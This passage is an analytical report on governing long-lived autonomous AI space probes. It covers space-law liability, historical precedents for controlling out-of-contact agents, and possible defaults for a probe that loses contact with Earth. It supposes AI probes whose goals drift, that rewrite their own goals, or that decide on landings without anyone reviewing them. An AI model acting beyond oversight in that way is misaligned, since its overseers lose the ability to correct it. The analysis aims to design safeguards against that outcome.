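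The evidence from 1967 on whether Article VI is self-executing is mixed. The chief American negotiator, Arthur Goldberg, told the Senate that only the provisions he had identified were self-executing, and Article VI was not among them. Paul Dembling, NASA's general counsel and a member of the delegation, wrote that the article would prohibit strictly private, unregulated activity in space. Montgomery replies that even if it did, Congress would have to put the ban into effect.

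Her argument about who in Washington can enforce the duty is strong. It does not affect the duty the United States owes to other countries, which she explicitly says she does not analyse. An American company could therefore have every right under US law to launch an unsupervised probe while the United States was breaking its promise to other states.

Montgomery also suggests that Congress might reasonably decide not to regulate asteroid mining, because it will happen too far away to endanger anyone. That argument is weaker for missions that last decades, since a mining probe could return to Earth with its cargo, or another country could send a craft to the same asteroid twenty years later. When she wrote in 2018, Congress required licences for launches, re-entries, satellite transmissions and photography of Earth, but not for every space activity. Britain and France had chosen to regulate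 all space activities.

### Which state has to supervise

Article VI gives the duty to the "appropriate" state but does not define the term. According to the International Institute of Space Law's working group, most writers think it includes at least the state with jurisdiction over the spacecraft.

The group considered the example of a communications satellite. Its operator is in one country, the company that built and maintains its AI is in a second, and the cloud server and data centre it uses are in a third and a fourth. One member argued that the AI company's home state could be responsible, since it might be the only state able to supervise the software through maintenance and updates. Others preferred to hold responsible the state that deploys and operates the satellite. The group did not decide between these views.

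The first view has some appeal for a learning system, because the operator may not understand the software well enough to supervise it. But for a probe out of contact, that advantage disappears once the last update is sent.

The developer's state may avoid liability. While states were negotiating the Liability Convention, the United States proposed counting a state as a launching state if it took an active and substantial part in a launch. Japan interpreted this to exclude a state that merely manufactured the spacecraft or gave technical help. If courts took the same view today, a country would not become a launching state merely by supplying a probe's AI.

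Machines that copy themselves also complicate liability. Article VIII protects the ownership of objects built on a celestial body as well as those launched from Earth, so a company could own a probe that its first probe built from an asteroid. But liability depends on who launched an object. The injured state might argue that the copy counts as part of the original, while the other side would reply that no state launched it.

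### Proposals for new rules

Li proposes three changes to the Liability Convention. The definition of a launching state would expand to cover states and private companies that control the AI. States would agree on standards of care that vary with the AI's autonomy. Finally, a launching state that had properly certified the AI would no longer be automatically liable for damage on the ground, and the victim would have to prove a breach of the new standards.

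The third change would shift much of the risk from the state that approved the launch to people who had no say in it. Li argues that victims can now get much better information about spacecraft, so proving fault is no longer impossible. That may be true of a recent rocket failure, but the most important evidence about an isolated probe could be in its memory, which it may never transmit. Li also says that a learning system becomes harder to predict over time, which is a reason to give less weight to a certificate issued at launch. His proposal does include a safeguard, since automatic liability would stay as it is until states had adopted certification standards.

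The International Institute of Space Law's working group recommends borrowing liability rules from aviation and shipping. Operators would be liable without proof of fault and would have to carry insurance, and an international fund would cover damage beyond the insured amount. The fund suits long missions better than a system that depends on one company, because it can outlast its members. The group also recommends keeping logs of the AI's decisions and creating a working group on AI within the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which could begin with non-binding guidelines.

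The working group suggests reviewing the rules every one to two years. A 40-year mission would therefore span 20 to 40 reviews, but the probe would still follow the rules that applied at launch unless its makers could update it.

Ormsbee's *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law* (2025) is mainly about crowded orbits around Earth. SpaceX's satellites made tens of thousands of automatic manoeuvres to avoid collisions in the first half of 2024. When software has to move a satellite within seconds, governments have no time for the consultation that Article IX provides for.

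He proposes letting the satellites' computers consult each other instantly. American regulators would use existing launch and radio licences to make operators disclose how much their systems decide for themselves. The legal definition of harmful interference would account for chain reactions, in which debris from one collision causes others. He suggests a "reasonable person" standard for deciding who is responsible for an automated decision.

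The time available to act, *h*, can be too short for human intervention near Earth, and the round-trip signal time, 2*d*, is too long at Proxima Centauri. Instant consultation solves the first problem. It could also help two distant probes that met, provided their makers had given them a common protocol before launch. Disclosure is useful in both settings. The "reasonable person" standard is harder to apply to an old machine, because a court would have to choose between what a reasonable person knew at launch and at the time of the damage.

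### A forty-year probe changes hands

Suppose a company in state A builds a learning probe to survey asteroids for forty years. State A licenses the mission and registers the probe, which is launched from its territory. In year 10 the company sells the probe to a buyer in state B but continues to maintain its software under contract. In year 15 the company becomes insolvent. In year 30 the probe autonomously changes course and damages a spacecraft that state C launched and owns.

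| Year | Event | Who answers | What the treaties leave unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Launch | A, which must authorise and supervise the mission | How closely A has to supervise |
| 10 | Sale to a company in B | A is still the launching state, and B becomes responsible for the buyer's activities | Whether A, B or both must supervise |
| 15 | The seller becomes insolvent | A and B, whose duties do not change | Who maintains the software and pays for it |
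| 30 | Damage to C's spacecraft | A, if C can prove a fault for which A is answerable | Whether the buyer's faults count against A, and what fault means for an AI |

In year 10, state A's probe is sold in orbit to a buyer in state B. The sale does not change the probe's launching state, as the International Institute of Space Law's working group confirms. Only a launching state can be a state of registry, so the probe stays on A's register unless B took part in the launch. On the majority view, A then has to help supervise a mission whose operators work in another country, where A cannot inspect their offices or easily collect a fine.

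If A's national law required it to approve the sale, A could withhold approval until B agreed to take over supervision and cover any claims. Such an agreement would let A recover money from B but would not stop C from claiming against A.

The working group recommends that liability pass to the new owner, because the owner controls the spacecraft and can manage its risks. This makes sense for a satellite that obeys commands. But if a probe was already out of contact when it was sold, the buyer could not control it, and the seller's engineers would have been the last people to influence what it did.

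States commonly require operators to reimburse them for any damages the state has to pay, according to von der Dunk. If an operator is insolvent by year 15, that obligation may be worth very little, and insurance helps only if somebody is still paying the premiums. For the same reason, some rules for mines and nuclear waste require operators to set money aside in advance.

If a company sells a probe and later becomes insolvent, national law determines what happens to its codes, test equipment and records, because the Outer Space Treaty has no provision on insolvency. An insolvency administrator works mainly for the creditors and may have no reason to pay engineers to look after somebody else's probe. The buyer could still own the probe and hold a valid licence, yet be unable to understand its software. Governments could reduce this risk by requiring the seller to deposit copies of the codes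 and records with a third party before launch.

In year 30, C has to show that somebody was at fault. If the seller's engineers tested the probe badly before launch, A is answerable for them, but the evidence is thirty years old and may have disappeared with the company. If the buyer ignored warnings in year 29, the evidence is recent, but the buyer is B's responsibility, and C cannot claim against B under the Liability Convention because B is not a launching state. C might argue that the probe remains a national activity of A because A registered it, which would make A answerable for the buyer as well. C could also accuse B of failing to supervise under Article VI, but neither argument is certain to succeed.

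If everyone acted carefully but the AI made a bad choice, C may recover nothing. If the same probe had crashed on C's territory, A would have to pay without proof of fault. If the damaged spacecraft had belonged to one of A's own companies, the Convention would not apply, because it does not cover damage to a launching state's own nationals.

### Arguments without a ruling

No court has ruled on a learning machine that operated in space for decades, because nobody has yet flown one. Even ordinary space accidents have produced little legal precedent. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada, and the two governments eventually negotiated a payment of C$3 million. A 2009 collision between a dead Russian satellite and Iridium 33, a working American one, could have tested the fault standard, but neither government brought a claim under the Liability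 Convention.

The International Institute of Space Law states that its working group's report is not its formal position, and the group's members disagreed about which state must supervise. The opinions are therefore only as persuasive as their reasoning. A government facing a large claim would probably choose whichever interpretation of the duty would cost it least.

A ruling would also affect only people and states. If a tribunal found in year 33 that A had failed in its duty to supervise, it could award compensation to C, and other states might tighten their licences. But the probe would have seven years of its mission left, and if it was out of contact, nobody could change how it operated.

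## Precedents from mines, nuclear waste, trusts and distant agents

Courts can punish a probe's owner but cannot reach the probe, so any rule about its conduct has to take effect before it leaves. Weapons makers, waste engineers and people writing wills have long worked under the same limit. Trading companies and navies faced a problem closer to that of AI, because they relied on people who could think for themselves but could not receive orders in time.

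### Mines that disarm themselves

Mines that drifted loose in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept sinking Chinese fishing and trading boats after the fighting stopped. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907, as published by the U.S. State Department, banned unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless at most an hour after the person who laid them loses control. It also required anchored mines to become harmless once they break loose from their moorings. The trigger is elapsed time or a broken mooring, so neither kind of mine needs a message from its owner to disarm.

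The convention has had little direct force, partly because it binds states only in wars where every belligerent has joined it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, and that it does not cover modern mines, which react to a ship without touching it. The convention did influence customary law, the rules that states treat as binding without a treaty.

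*Amended Protocol II* (1996), part of a treaty on conventional weapons, sets stricter limits for antipersonnel mines on land. At most 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If 10% do fail to destroy themselves, the back-up must deactivate at least 99% of those to meet the second limit.

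The back-up to a mine's self-destruct circuit relies on a part that runs out permanently, such as a battery. The circuit has to act at the right moment, but the battery goes flat even if everything else in the mine has broken.

Soldiers may lay mines by hand without either mechanism if they fence, mark and guard the area and clear it before they leave. They can instead hand the area to another state's forces that accept the same duties. Some force must therefore stay responsible for a mine with no timer until it is cleared. The protocol excuses an army that loses the ground to enemy attack, which is when this responsibility is most likely to lapse. The new occupier must then protect civilians as far as it can, but it may not know where the mines are.

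### The field record in Kuwait

The largest test of self-destructing mines came in the Gulf War of 1991, when American forces scattered about 118,000 of them. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's auditors, explains how they work. After landing, a mine tests its own circuits, and about 0.5% fail the test and blow up at once. The others arm themselves and explode when 80% to 100% of a preset time has passed. The usual settings are 4 hours, 48 hours and 15 days, and the battery should be dead within 120 days.

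The US Department of Defense claimed that only one mine in 10,000 would fail to destroy itself, which implies about 12 duds in the whole war. The company CMS, which cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield, reported finding 1,977 duds. That is 1.7% of all the mines used in the war, without counting any duds in the other six sectors or Iraq.

The count may be too high. CMS listed 746 duds of one type of anti-tank mine, although the military had recorded firing only 432. Either the clearance teams misidentified some duds or the forces fired more mines than they recorded. The Department of Defense also objected that the auditors had confused unexploded ordnance with landmines. But it offered no figures of its own, and its programme manager for mines had visited the clearance operation and thought CMS's records accurate. Even if CMS had counted three times as many duds as there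 were, the failure rate would still be more than 50 times the official one.

The 1.7% figure is well inside the protocol's 30-day limit of 10%. Compliance with the 120-day limit is harder to judge because that limit counts only mines that still function as mines, which excludes a mine that has a flat battery but is still full of explosive. Former CMS staff told GAO that mines they believed were duds had exploded for no apparent reason more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the heat. A switched-off probe could also be dangerous if it was already on a collision course.

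The official figure was based on 14 years of tests at a proving ground. Testers tried almost 67,000 mines, and none was still live afterwards. Taken alone, that result would put the rate of live mines below about one in 22,000 with 95% confidence, but only in conditions like those of the proving ground. According to Army manuals, the mines are less reliable on sand, snow, vegetation and hard surfaces. A later Army study found that more than 7% of one type were duds, or more than 10% with the longer timer. All American mines since 1970 have used the same self-destruct design, so a weakness in it could affect every type. Makers of a remote AI would face the same problem if they tested a thousand copies in one laboratory, because no copy would be tested in conditions the laboratory left out.

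Checking each device is difficult. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against mines, reported that scientists could not build a tester that checked every self-destruct mechanism in one mine system with complete accuracy. According to court documents it cited, 40% of that system's antipersonnel mines were hazardous duds.

A timer can also endanger people who do not know about it. In March 2026, American-type anti-tank mines appeared in a village near Shiraz, Iran, according to CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz*. CBS could not verify the images, and the US military declined to comment. Iranian state television reported several deaths. An adviser at Human Rights Watch warned that such a mine could explode hours or days after landing, even if no one touched it. According to a campaign report quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces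 Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026), American forces may have used such mines in or near populated areas of Iran that month.

Most states have banned antipersonnel mines altogether. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts 162 countries bound by the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, but five left it in 2025 and 2026, and Ukraine claimed to suspend it. Antipersonnel mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025. That total includes improvised mines and is weak evidence of how well timers work. The withdrawals show one advantage of a built-in limit, since a government that leaves the treaty still cannot revive a mine's flat battery from a distance.

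Designers of an AI system could copy two features of these mines. The machine could test its shutdown mechanism before starting work and stay off if the test failed, and its working life could depend on a part that runs out. But a mine loses its military value within days, so ending its life early wastes little, while a probe may need forty years to do its job. A mine also cannot replace its battery, whereas a probe that repairs itself might make a new one. The limit would hold only if the probe could not make the part itself, as with the delivered parts in NASA's plan for a lunar factory.

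### Waste that nobody has to guard

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, or WIPP, holds waste from the American nuclear weapons programme in a bed of salt about 655 metres beneath New Mexico. Federal rules limit how much radioactivity may escape from it over 10,000 years, which is far longer than any government has lasted.

*Active control* of a site means guarding it, monitoring it and carrying out repairs. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Assurance requirements*, operators should keep this up for as long as practicable, but their safety calculations may count on it for only the first 100 years of the 10,000-year period. This limit applies only to the calculations and does not permit operators to abandon the site after a century. The Code's guidance also commits the government to keeping ownership of such sites.

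After that, safety has to be passive. Salt flows slowly under pressure and will close around the waste even with no staff or budget.

Nobody knows yet whether the passive controls work. WIPP opened in 1999, and its most serious accident so far was a failure of active control. In February 2014 a drum burst underground because workers at another laboratory had packed it with an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste. A little radioactivity reached the surface, and the plant stopped receiving waste for about three years. An institution that had money and staff and was watching the site closely made a serious mistake within 15 years, so it seems generous to count on active control for a century.

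The accounting rule would work well for an AI system. An originator could plan to stay in contact for as long as possible, but show that the machine would be acceptably safe even if all supervision ended on a fixed date. For a spacecraft, that date should probably come well before year 100. Voyager's operators have run the mission for 49 years, and by 2020 they could command Voyager 2 through only one antenna.

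Passive safety is harder to transfer from buried waste, which only has to stay where it is, to a probe that has to act. The closest equivalent is a physical limit, such as carrying too little fuel to return to Earth. That limit would hold whatever the software learned, as long as the probe could not make more fuel. It would also rule out some useful responses to an emergency, so designers would have to give up part of the mission for safety.

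### Warnings meant to last 10,000 years

People might still drill into the WIPP nuclear waste repository by accident once it is no longer guarded. In *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude?*, one expert team, Benford, Kirkwood and colleagues, estimated the chance at between 1% and 25% over 10,000 years. If the risk were equal in every century, it would be between 0.01% and 0.3% per century. The wide range reflects how little anyone can know about drilling thousands of years from now.

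The law requires permanent markers at the site. In 1991, Sandia National Laboratories asked two teams to design some. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) reports the results. The teams' 13 members included a linguist, anthropologists, astronomers and an artist. Two of them, Frank Drake and Jon Lomberg, had helped make the record of sounds and pictures that each Voyager spacecraft carries.

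The teams had to assume that a reader might share no language with them, so they divided the message into levels, from a simple signal that people had made something here, through a warning of danger, to detailed scientific records. One team proposed fields of huge spikes and thorn-like shapes that would feel threatening even to someone who could not read. Trauth reports that the experts agreed on several principles. The message must be truthful, it should use several languages as well as pictures and diagrams, and its materials should not be worth stealing. The last principle reflects how later generations took the stone and metal from many ancient monuments.

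The experts expected the markers to become less effective over time, at a rate that would depend on who was digging, why, and with what technology. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Passive institutional controls*, WIPP can count markers and records as reducing the risk for no more than several hundred years, and it can never assume that they eliminate it.

Critics have also questioned the project's assumption that people who understood what was buried would leave it alone, and asked whether markers might do harm. Warnings on ancient tombs did not stop robbers, and a field of giant spikes in an empty desert would be an obvious place for an archaeologist to dig. Some would rather leave a site unmarked, which protects it from curious people but not from somebody drilling for oil.

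Real warnings have a mixed record over much shorter periods. Along Japan's north-eastern coast, stones put up after past tsunamis mark where not to build. The villagers of Aneyoshi heeded the warning on their stone, and their houses escaped the tsunami of 2011. Elsewhere people had built below the stones. The Aneyoshi stone was then less than 80 years old, and its readers spoke the same language as the people who carved it.

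In 1984 the linguist Thomas Sebeok suggested relying less on any single message to warn people about nuclear waste. Each generation would rewrite the warning for the next, and an "atomic priesthood" would keep people away with ritual and legend. Rewriting would help keep the warning readable as language changed, but each new version could introduce errors, much as repeated copying could alter a probe's mandate. The priesthood would also have a reason to exploit its secret knowledge.

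For a remote AI system, this work applies mainly to the people at home. A steward who inherits a probe needs records that survive and still make sense, kept in several forms and places. The steward's task is much harder than that of a driller at a nuclear waste site, who only has to understand "keep out". The group that took over ISEE-3, for example, had to reconstruct the spacecraft's command format.

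### Trusts and the dead hand

A person who puts money in a trust can direct its use after she dies, when nobody can ask her what she meant. English judges began limiting this power in the seventeenth century with the *rule against perpetuities*. Under the traditional rule, a gift is valid only if it is certain to take effect or fail within 21 years of the death of somebody alive when the trust began.

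Suppose a man leaves his house to the first of his grandchildren to reach 30, and none has done so when he dies. A grandchild might be born after his death, every relative who was alive when he died might die soon after the birth, and the child might then turn 30 more than 21 years after those deaths. Under the traditional rule, that possibility voids the gift from the start, however unlikely it is. The rule lets people provide only for those they know and for a generation after them.

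The rule against perpetuities, which limits how long a trust can tie up property, has weakened in recent decades. England replaced it in 2009 with a fixed 125-year period for most new trusts, and some American states abolished it to attract business. *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* (Sitkoff and Schanzenbach, 2005) estimated that about $100 billion had moved to those states. A limit on how long a probe may follow its original mandate would face the same pressure, because a company could launch from the country with the loosest limit.

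The idea behind the rule suits AI quite well. A mandate could expire unless somebody renewed it, with the period tied to the careers of people who understood what the originator wanted. But an isolated probe may have no one to take over when its mandate ends, unlike a trust, whose property goes to a living owner who can decide what to do with it. The originator of the probe's mandate therefore still has to decide what happens after it expires.

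Charitable trusts may last forever, and their purposes sometimes become impossible. Under the *cy-près* ("as near as possible") doctrine, a court can then choose a similar purpose. *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867) concerned a bequest to promote the abolition of slavery in the United States. The Thirteenth Amendment had ended slavery after the donor's death, so a Massachusetts court redirected the money to educating freed slaves.

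Courts have been less willing to act when a purpose is merely wasteful. Beryl Buck left oil shares worth around $10 million to help the needy and support other charitable work in Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the country. The shares were soon worth hundreds of millions. The foundation in charge asked to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby, and in 1986 a court refused. Supporters of the decision thought donors needed to be able to trust that their instructions would be followed. Opponents thought Buck would have written different instructions if she had known how much money there would be.

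A probe could face either kind of case. The planet it was sent to map might not exist, or might be far less interesting than its neighbour. Its makers could write a cy-près clause that defined failure narrowly and ranked some substitute purposes in advance. They could not easily copy the separation of roles. A trustee who wants to change a charity's purpose has to persuade a judge, and other people can argue against the change. An isolated machine would both propose the change and decide whether to allow it, and if its goals had drifted, it might conclude that its old purpose had failed.

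### The East India Company's servants

Starting in 1600, the directors of the East India Company ran a trading business in Asia from London. A letter took about six months to reach Bengal by sail, and because ships waited for the seasonal winds, a reply could take well over a year. The directors sent long, detailed instructions. Local councils voted on decisions and sent home copies of their minutes, so the directors could see who had argued for what, though usually too late to change the decision.

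The English East India Company paid its employees very little. In the early eighteenth century, a junior clerk earned £5 a year. The company let employees trade within Asia on their own account but reserved most of the trade between Asia and Europe for itself. In *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, Santhi Hejeebu (2005) argues that this private trade, which older histories often treat as a drain on the company's profits, also helped the directors keep control. A dismissed employee lost both his salary and the trading privileges that made him rich, so the threat of dismissal was effective even from London.

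Some disobedience was productive. In *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (2006), Emily Erikson and Peter Bearman studied 4,572 of the company's voyages between 1601 and 1833. Captains who were supposed to return home often made extra trips between Asian ports for private profit. These trips linked the ports into a dense trading network that nobody in London had planned. A director reading about one such trip could hardly have told whether it would help or hurt the company in the long run, and an originator reading a probe's old reports would have the same difficulty.

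Dismissing an agent was slow and did not undo what he had done. The East India Company removed Elihu Yale as governor of Madras in 1692 after complaints about his private dealings, but he stayed in the city until 1699 and went home with a fortune.

Control broke down most badly after 1757, when military victory gave the company's men power over the rulers of Bengal. The directors sent out agreements that forbade their employees to accept large gifts. These reached Calcutta in January 1765, but the council left them unsigned. When the ruler died the next month, council members took large presents from his successor. They signed only after Robert Clive arrived in May with authority from London. The instructions were clear and arrived on time, but they failed because the people who had to apply them stood to lose by it, and for four months nobody present could force them to comply.

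A broad prohibition by Parliament was no more successful. In 1784 it declared schemes of conquest in India repugnant to the nation's wishes. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798, nonetheless fought a series of wars that greatly enlarged British territory. He left office in 1805 under heavy criticism from the directors, but the conquests were complete by then and Britain kept most of them. The delegation model leaves out irreversible acts such as these conquests.

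Studies of contracts also measure success by what the directors wanted, but much of the harm fell on other people. Company servants abused tax exemptions to undercut Bengali merchants. The company went on collecting revenue during the famine of 1770, which killed millions. An AI system could likewise serve its originator faithfully and still do great harm to people its mandate left out.

The company's main ways of controlling its servants would work poorly on a machine. The servants hoped to retire to England, where the directors could sue them, and a replacement could sail on the next ship. The threat of a lawsuit at home would not deter a probe that never returns, and its replacement might take decades to arrive. However, engineers can test copies of an AI before it leaves, while the directors could only ask for references and a financial bond.

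### Letters of last resort

British submarine commanders carry orders to follow if a nuclear attack has destroyed their government. The Royal Navy has kept at least one submarine with nuclear missiles at sea since 1969. On patrol it listens for radio messages but normally sends none, to avoid revealing its position. Each new prime minister handwrites a letter containing the orders to the commander of each of the four submarines. Each letter stays in a safe aboard, and officials destroy it unread when the prime minister leaves office.

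The contents of the letters are secret. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, who has interviewed prime ministers and naval officers, the options include retaliating, holding fire, joining an ally's navy and leaving the decision to the commander. The commander must first establish that the government no longer exists. Hennessy reports that one of several checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

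An originator could borrow several parts of this arrangement. The letter applies only after a series of checks on independent signals, so a broken receiver alone should not trigger it. It is short and deals with a single situation. A prime minister who wants the commander to use judgement has to choose that option, whereas a probe's makers might grant discretion by forgetting to cover a case. A new prime minister also replaces the letters, although a submarine already at sea presumably keeps the old one until it returns.

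No commander has ever had to open one of the letters in earnest, so there is no evidence that they would work. A patrol lasts months, so the author's intentions are still fairly recent, and the navy has trained the commander and can question him when he returns. He also cannot launch the missiles alone. An isolated AI might have to interpret its last orders forty years after their author wrote them, without a crew who could refuse to carry out its decision.

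The letter's secrecy also helps deter an attack, because an enemy cannot rule out retaliation even if the letter orders the commander to hold fire. Secrecy would not serve this purpose on a probe. Other users of space would be safer if they knew in advance what a silent probe would do, so its makers would have good reason to publish its final orders before launch.

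## What a machine should do when contact ends

An isolated AI system needs a *default on loss of contact*, which is what it does when messages stop. Engineers have given other machines three different defaults. If commands stopped for months, each Voyager would continue a reduced mission. Most JPL spacecraft would protect themselves, keep trying to receive signals and wait for people to restore contact. Mines that follow the 1996 rules destroy themselves or run down their batteries, even if their owner is still nearby.

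### Acting wrongly or stopping needlessly

The defaults differ mainly because the machines can do different amounts of harm. Let *p* be the probability that carrying on would be wrong, *H* the harm it would then cause, and *L* the value lost if the machine stopped when it could safely have carried on. Carrying on has an expected loss of *pH*, and stopping has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. Carrying on is therefore better only if

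*p* < *L* / (*L* + *H*).

A month after a battle, a mine has little military value left and could still kill someone. Its threshold for shutting down is close to 0, so even slight doubt justifies disarming it. Voyager's threshold is close to 1, because a mistake in empty space would hurt nobody and no other spacecraft could soon replace its measurements.

Waiting makes sense if somebody is likely to answer. Suppose a reply comes with probability *r* and always leads to the right choice, while the delay causes a loss of *W*. Waiting is then better than stopping for good if *r*(1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *W*. A Mars rover facing a strange rock should wait, because it will almost certainly get an answer within a day or so. As *r* approaches zero, a machine that waits will probably never get a reply, so the result is nearly the same as stopping for good.

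One machine can have different defaults for different functions. Voyager is built to continue when commands stop, but after a serious power fault its last resort is to send a bare carrier signal and wait for engineers, according to Matsumoto.

### Why a machine cannot interpret silence

Suppose a machine's makers thought its receiver was as likely to break as they were to disappear, both at launch and in any later year. Twenty years of silence would then not favour either explanation. A long silence does rule out brief interruptions, such as the Sun passing between the machine and Earth.

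A machine can lose contact for reasons its designers might never anticipate. NASA lost a spacecraft while testing for a harmless loss of contact. Each of its twin STEREO probes, which observe the Sun, had a timer that restarted the probe after 72 hours without a command. According to SpaceRef, the restart was supposed to clear any fault that was blocking commands. In 2015 both probes would pass behind the Sun as seen from Earth. STEREO-A would be out of contact from 24 March to 7 July, long enough for about 35 restarts, and engineers could not change the timer. They therefore tested both probes in 2014 by sending nothing for three days.

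STEREO-A passed its test. STEREO-B restarted on schedule on 1 October, but its star tracker then failed to determine which way the probe was pointing. NASA (2015) worked out what probably happened next. The software switched on the gyroscopes, which broke within seconds and reported a false rotation. The software used spinning wheels and then thrusters to counter it, which set the probe spinning. The solar panels would have turned edge-on to the Sun, and the battery would have run down within hours.

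Engineers then stopped transmitting for three days so that the timer would restart the probe again (NASA, 2014). They did not pick up its signal until August 2016 (SpaceNews, 2016), and the probe never returned to service. One lesson NASA drew was that operators should be able to change or disable such a timer, because restarts stress old equipment.

Voyager 2 fell silent in 2023 for another reason. According to Cosmos, a command for pointing its antenna contained a wrong parameter. Its receiver worked, and its controllers were trying to reach it.

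A machine can narrow down why contact ended if it has a second signal to check. A probe could test its receiver on a pulsar, a star that emits regular radio pulses. If the receiver worked, the problem would probably be in the antenna's pointing, the command decoder or something on Earth. If a beacon run by a separate organisation continued after the commands stopped, the probe could infer that somebody on Earth was still transmitting, but not whether its makers had shut down or only lost an antenna.

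### Five arrangements

A machine can wait for people, as spacecraft usually do today. Hein and Baxter note that a modern probe essentially waits for orders when it meets something new. They object that this is not an option at Alpha Centauri, the star system that includes Proxima, because the delay is too long. Waiting works best when the machine is stable, the decision can wait and somebody is there to make it. A machine could also wait forever for an organisation that no longer exists.

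A machine can be designed to *stop unless renewed*, like the many trains that brake automatically if the driver stops responding to a control. This design suits machines that are dangerous when running and safe when stopped. The states that accepted the mine rules support a stricter version, in which a mine stops working on schedule and nobody can extend its life.

Distance weakens this safeguard. If a probe at Proxima Centauri started doing harm, and people stopped sending renewals as soon as they heard, the last renewal would still arrive 8.5 years after the harm began. The probe could then continue until that renewal expired. The arrangement would also end a good mission if a budget dispute or a failed receiver interrupted the renewals.

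A machine that loses contact could act within fixed limits. Hein and Baxter's Philosopher probe, for example, would have to respect planetary protection, the rules against contaminating other worlds. Choosing the language model's authority carefully also helped in Maranto's simulated probe. Limits work best when the worst outcomes are few and people can describe them in advance. But somebody has to write the limits for a place nobody has seen, and the machine has to judge whether a limit applies.

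*Act on the system's own judgement.* Haqq-Misra's *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) says communication delays may make some autonomy inevitable on interstellar missions. Full discretion goes much further, and the closest proposal is the version of Hein and Baxter's Philosopher that could rewrite its own goals. The best case is an AI that sees far more than its makers could and still shares their goals. The main objection, raised in Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019), is that a self-improving probe could change itself so much that it endangered its mission or its creators. Drift in far shorter experiments makes this a reasonable concern.

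One option is not to send a probe at all. Few people oppose all interstellar probes, but several positions come close. *Against the Empire* (2008) argues that colonising inhabited worlds would irreparably damage their ecosystems, though it would allow very small research probes, assuming they could not contaminate anything. Haqq-Misra discusses "interstellar parks", whole planetary systems where little or no on-site exploration would be allowed. *Absolute Prioritization of Planetary Protection, Safety, and Avoiding Imperialism* (2019) reports that some scholars oppose even sending messages to aliens, partly because it is hard to decide who should speak for Earth. An AI probe that met aliens would raise the same problem.

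Not sending a machine makes most sense when a mistake would be irreversible and telescopes could answer much of the question. But it means missing whatever only a visit could discover, and one country's restraint does not bind the others. Haqq-Misra's working hypothesis is that too few spacefaring states will join new space treaties for them to matter.

### A probe reaches Proxima Centauri

Suppose an AI probe carrying a lander leaves for Proxima Centauri at a tenth of the speed of light. Carrying a lander that fast would require great progress in propulsion, since *Why planetary and exoplanetary protection differ* (2019) predicts that slow interstellar probes will take millennia to deliver landing modules. The agency that sent the probe closes in year 30, and its last message reaches the probe in year 33. In year 42 the probe goes into orbit around a planet and finds signs of life at its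 planned landing site. Its first report reaches Earth in about year 47. If anybody is there to reply, the earliest answer reaches the probe in about year 51.

| Arrangement | What happens in year 42 | If a steward replies in year 51 | If nobody ever replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for people | The probe stays in orbit and asks whether to land | It follows the steward's decision | It never lands |
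| Stop unless renewed, with ten-year renewals | It studies the planet, then shuts down in year 43 | It restarts, if its receiver is still on | It stays off |
| Fixed limits, including no landing where there may be life | It studies the planet from orbit | It lands only if the steward changes the limit | It continues from orbit |
| Own judgement | It decides whether to land | It may have landed years ago | Nobody reviews its choice |
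| Do not send | There is no probe | There is no report to answer | Astronomers rely on telescopes |

Under most of these arrangements, somebody has to decide how much evidence of life should prevent a landing. Suppose astronomers had put the chance of life at the site at 1%. The probe's instruments detect life 90% of the time when it is there, and give a false alarm 5% of the time when it isn't. After a positive result, the chance of life is

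(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 15%.

The signal is probably a false alarm, with a 15% chance that life is present. If contaminating a living world is 100 times as bad as missing the landing, the probe should land only if the chance of life is below about 1%. If contamination is only five times as bad, the threshold rises to about 17% and the probe should land. The probe can revise the 15% estimate by making more observations, but no instrument can measure how bad contamination would be.

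People disagree widely about the value of alien life. *Why planetary and exoplanetary protection differ* argues that protecting a rudimentary biosphere for science matters less on an exoplanet than in the solar system, because people will probably never study the exoplanet on site. A successful lander would undercut this argument. *Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets* (2016), a proposal to seed other planets with microbes, would leave alone any planet with multicellular life. It leaves open the possibility of displacing simpler life, but acknowledges the view that independently evolved life has value in itself. *Ethical Exploration and the Role of Planetary Protection in Disrupting Colonial Practices* (2020) calls for planners to consider even life that might arise in the future.

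The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), which sets the planetary protection standards that most space agencies follow, has no specific requirements for interstellar missions, according to Haqq-Misra. With no existing rule to follow, the agency would have to write its own limit before launch or leave the probe to decide a moral question.

Waiting would be worthwhile even if a reply were unlikely. If the 8.5 years in orbit used up a tenth of the landing's value, the probe should wait as long as the chance of a reply was above about 12%. But an abandoned orbiter could eventually fall onto the planet, carrying any microbes still alive aboard. NASA changed the final path of its Galileo probe to avoid that risk on Jupiter's moon Europa. The probe at Proxima should keep enough fuel to move away from the planet before its control system fails.

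If the agency used renewals, it would have to define stopping carefully. If each renewal lasted five years instead of ten, the probe would shut down in year 38 and be unable to brake. A one-tonne probe at a tenth of light speed carries as much energy as about 100 million tonnes of TNT. The shut-down probe would probably miss everything, but only if its makers had kept it off a collision course until it was ready to brake.

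An AI with full discretion might do better than any of these rules. It could invent a test nobody on Earth had thought of for distinguishing life from an unusual mineral. But it would have spent 42 years preparing to land, and agents in the fund-manager experiments tended to repeat the patterns in their own records. If it talked itself into landing, people wouldn't find out for more than four years.

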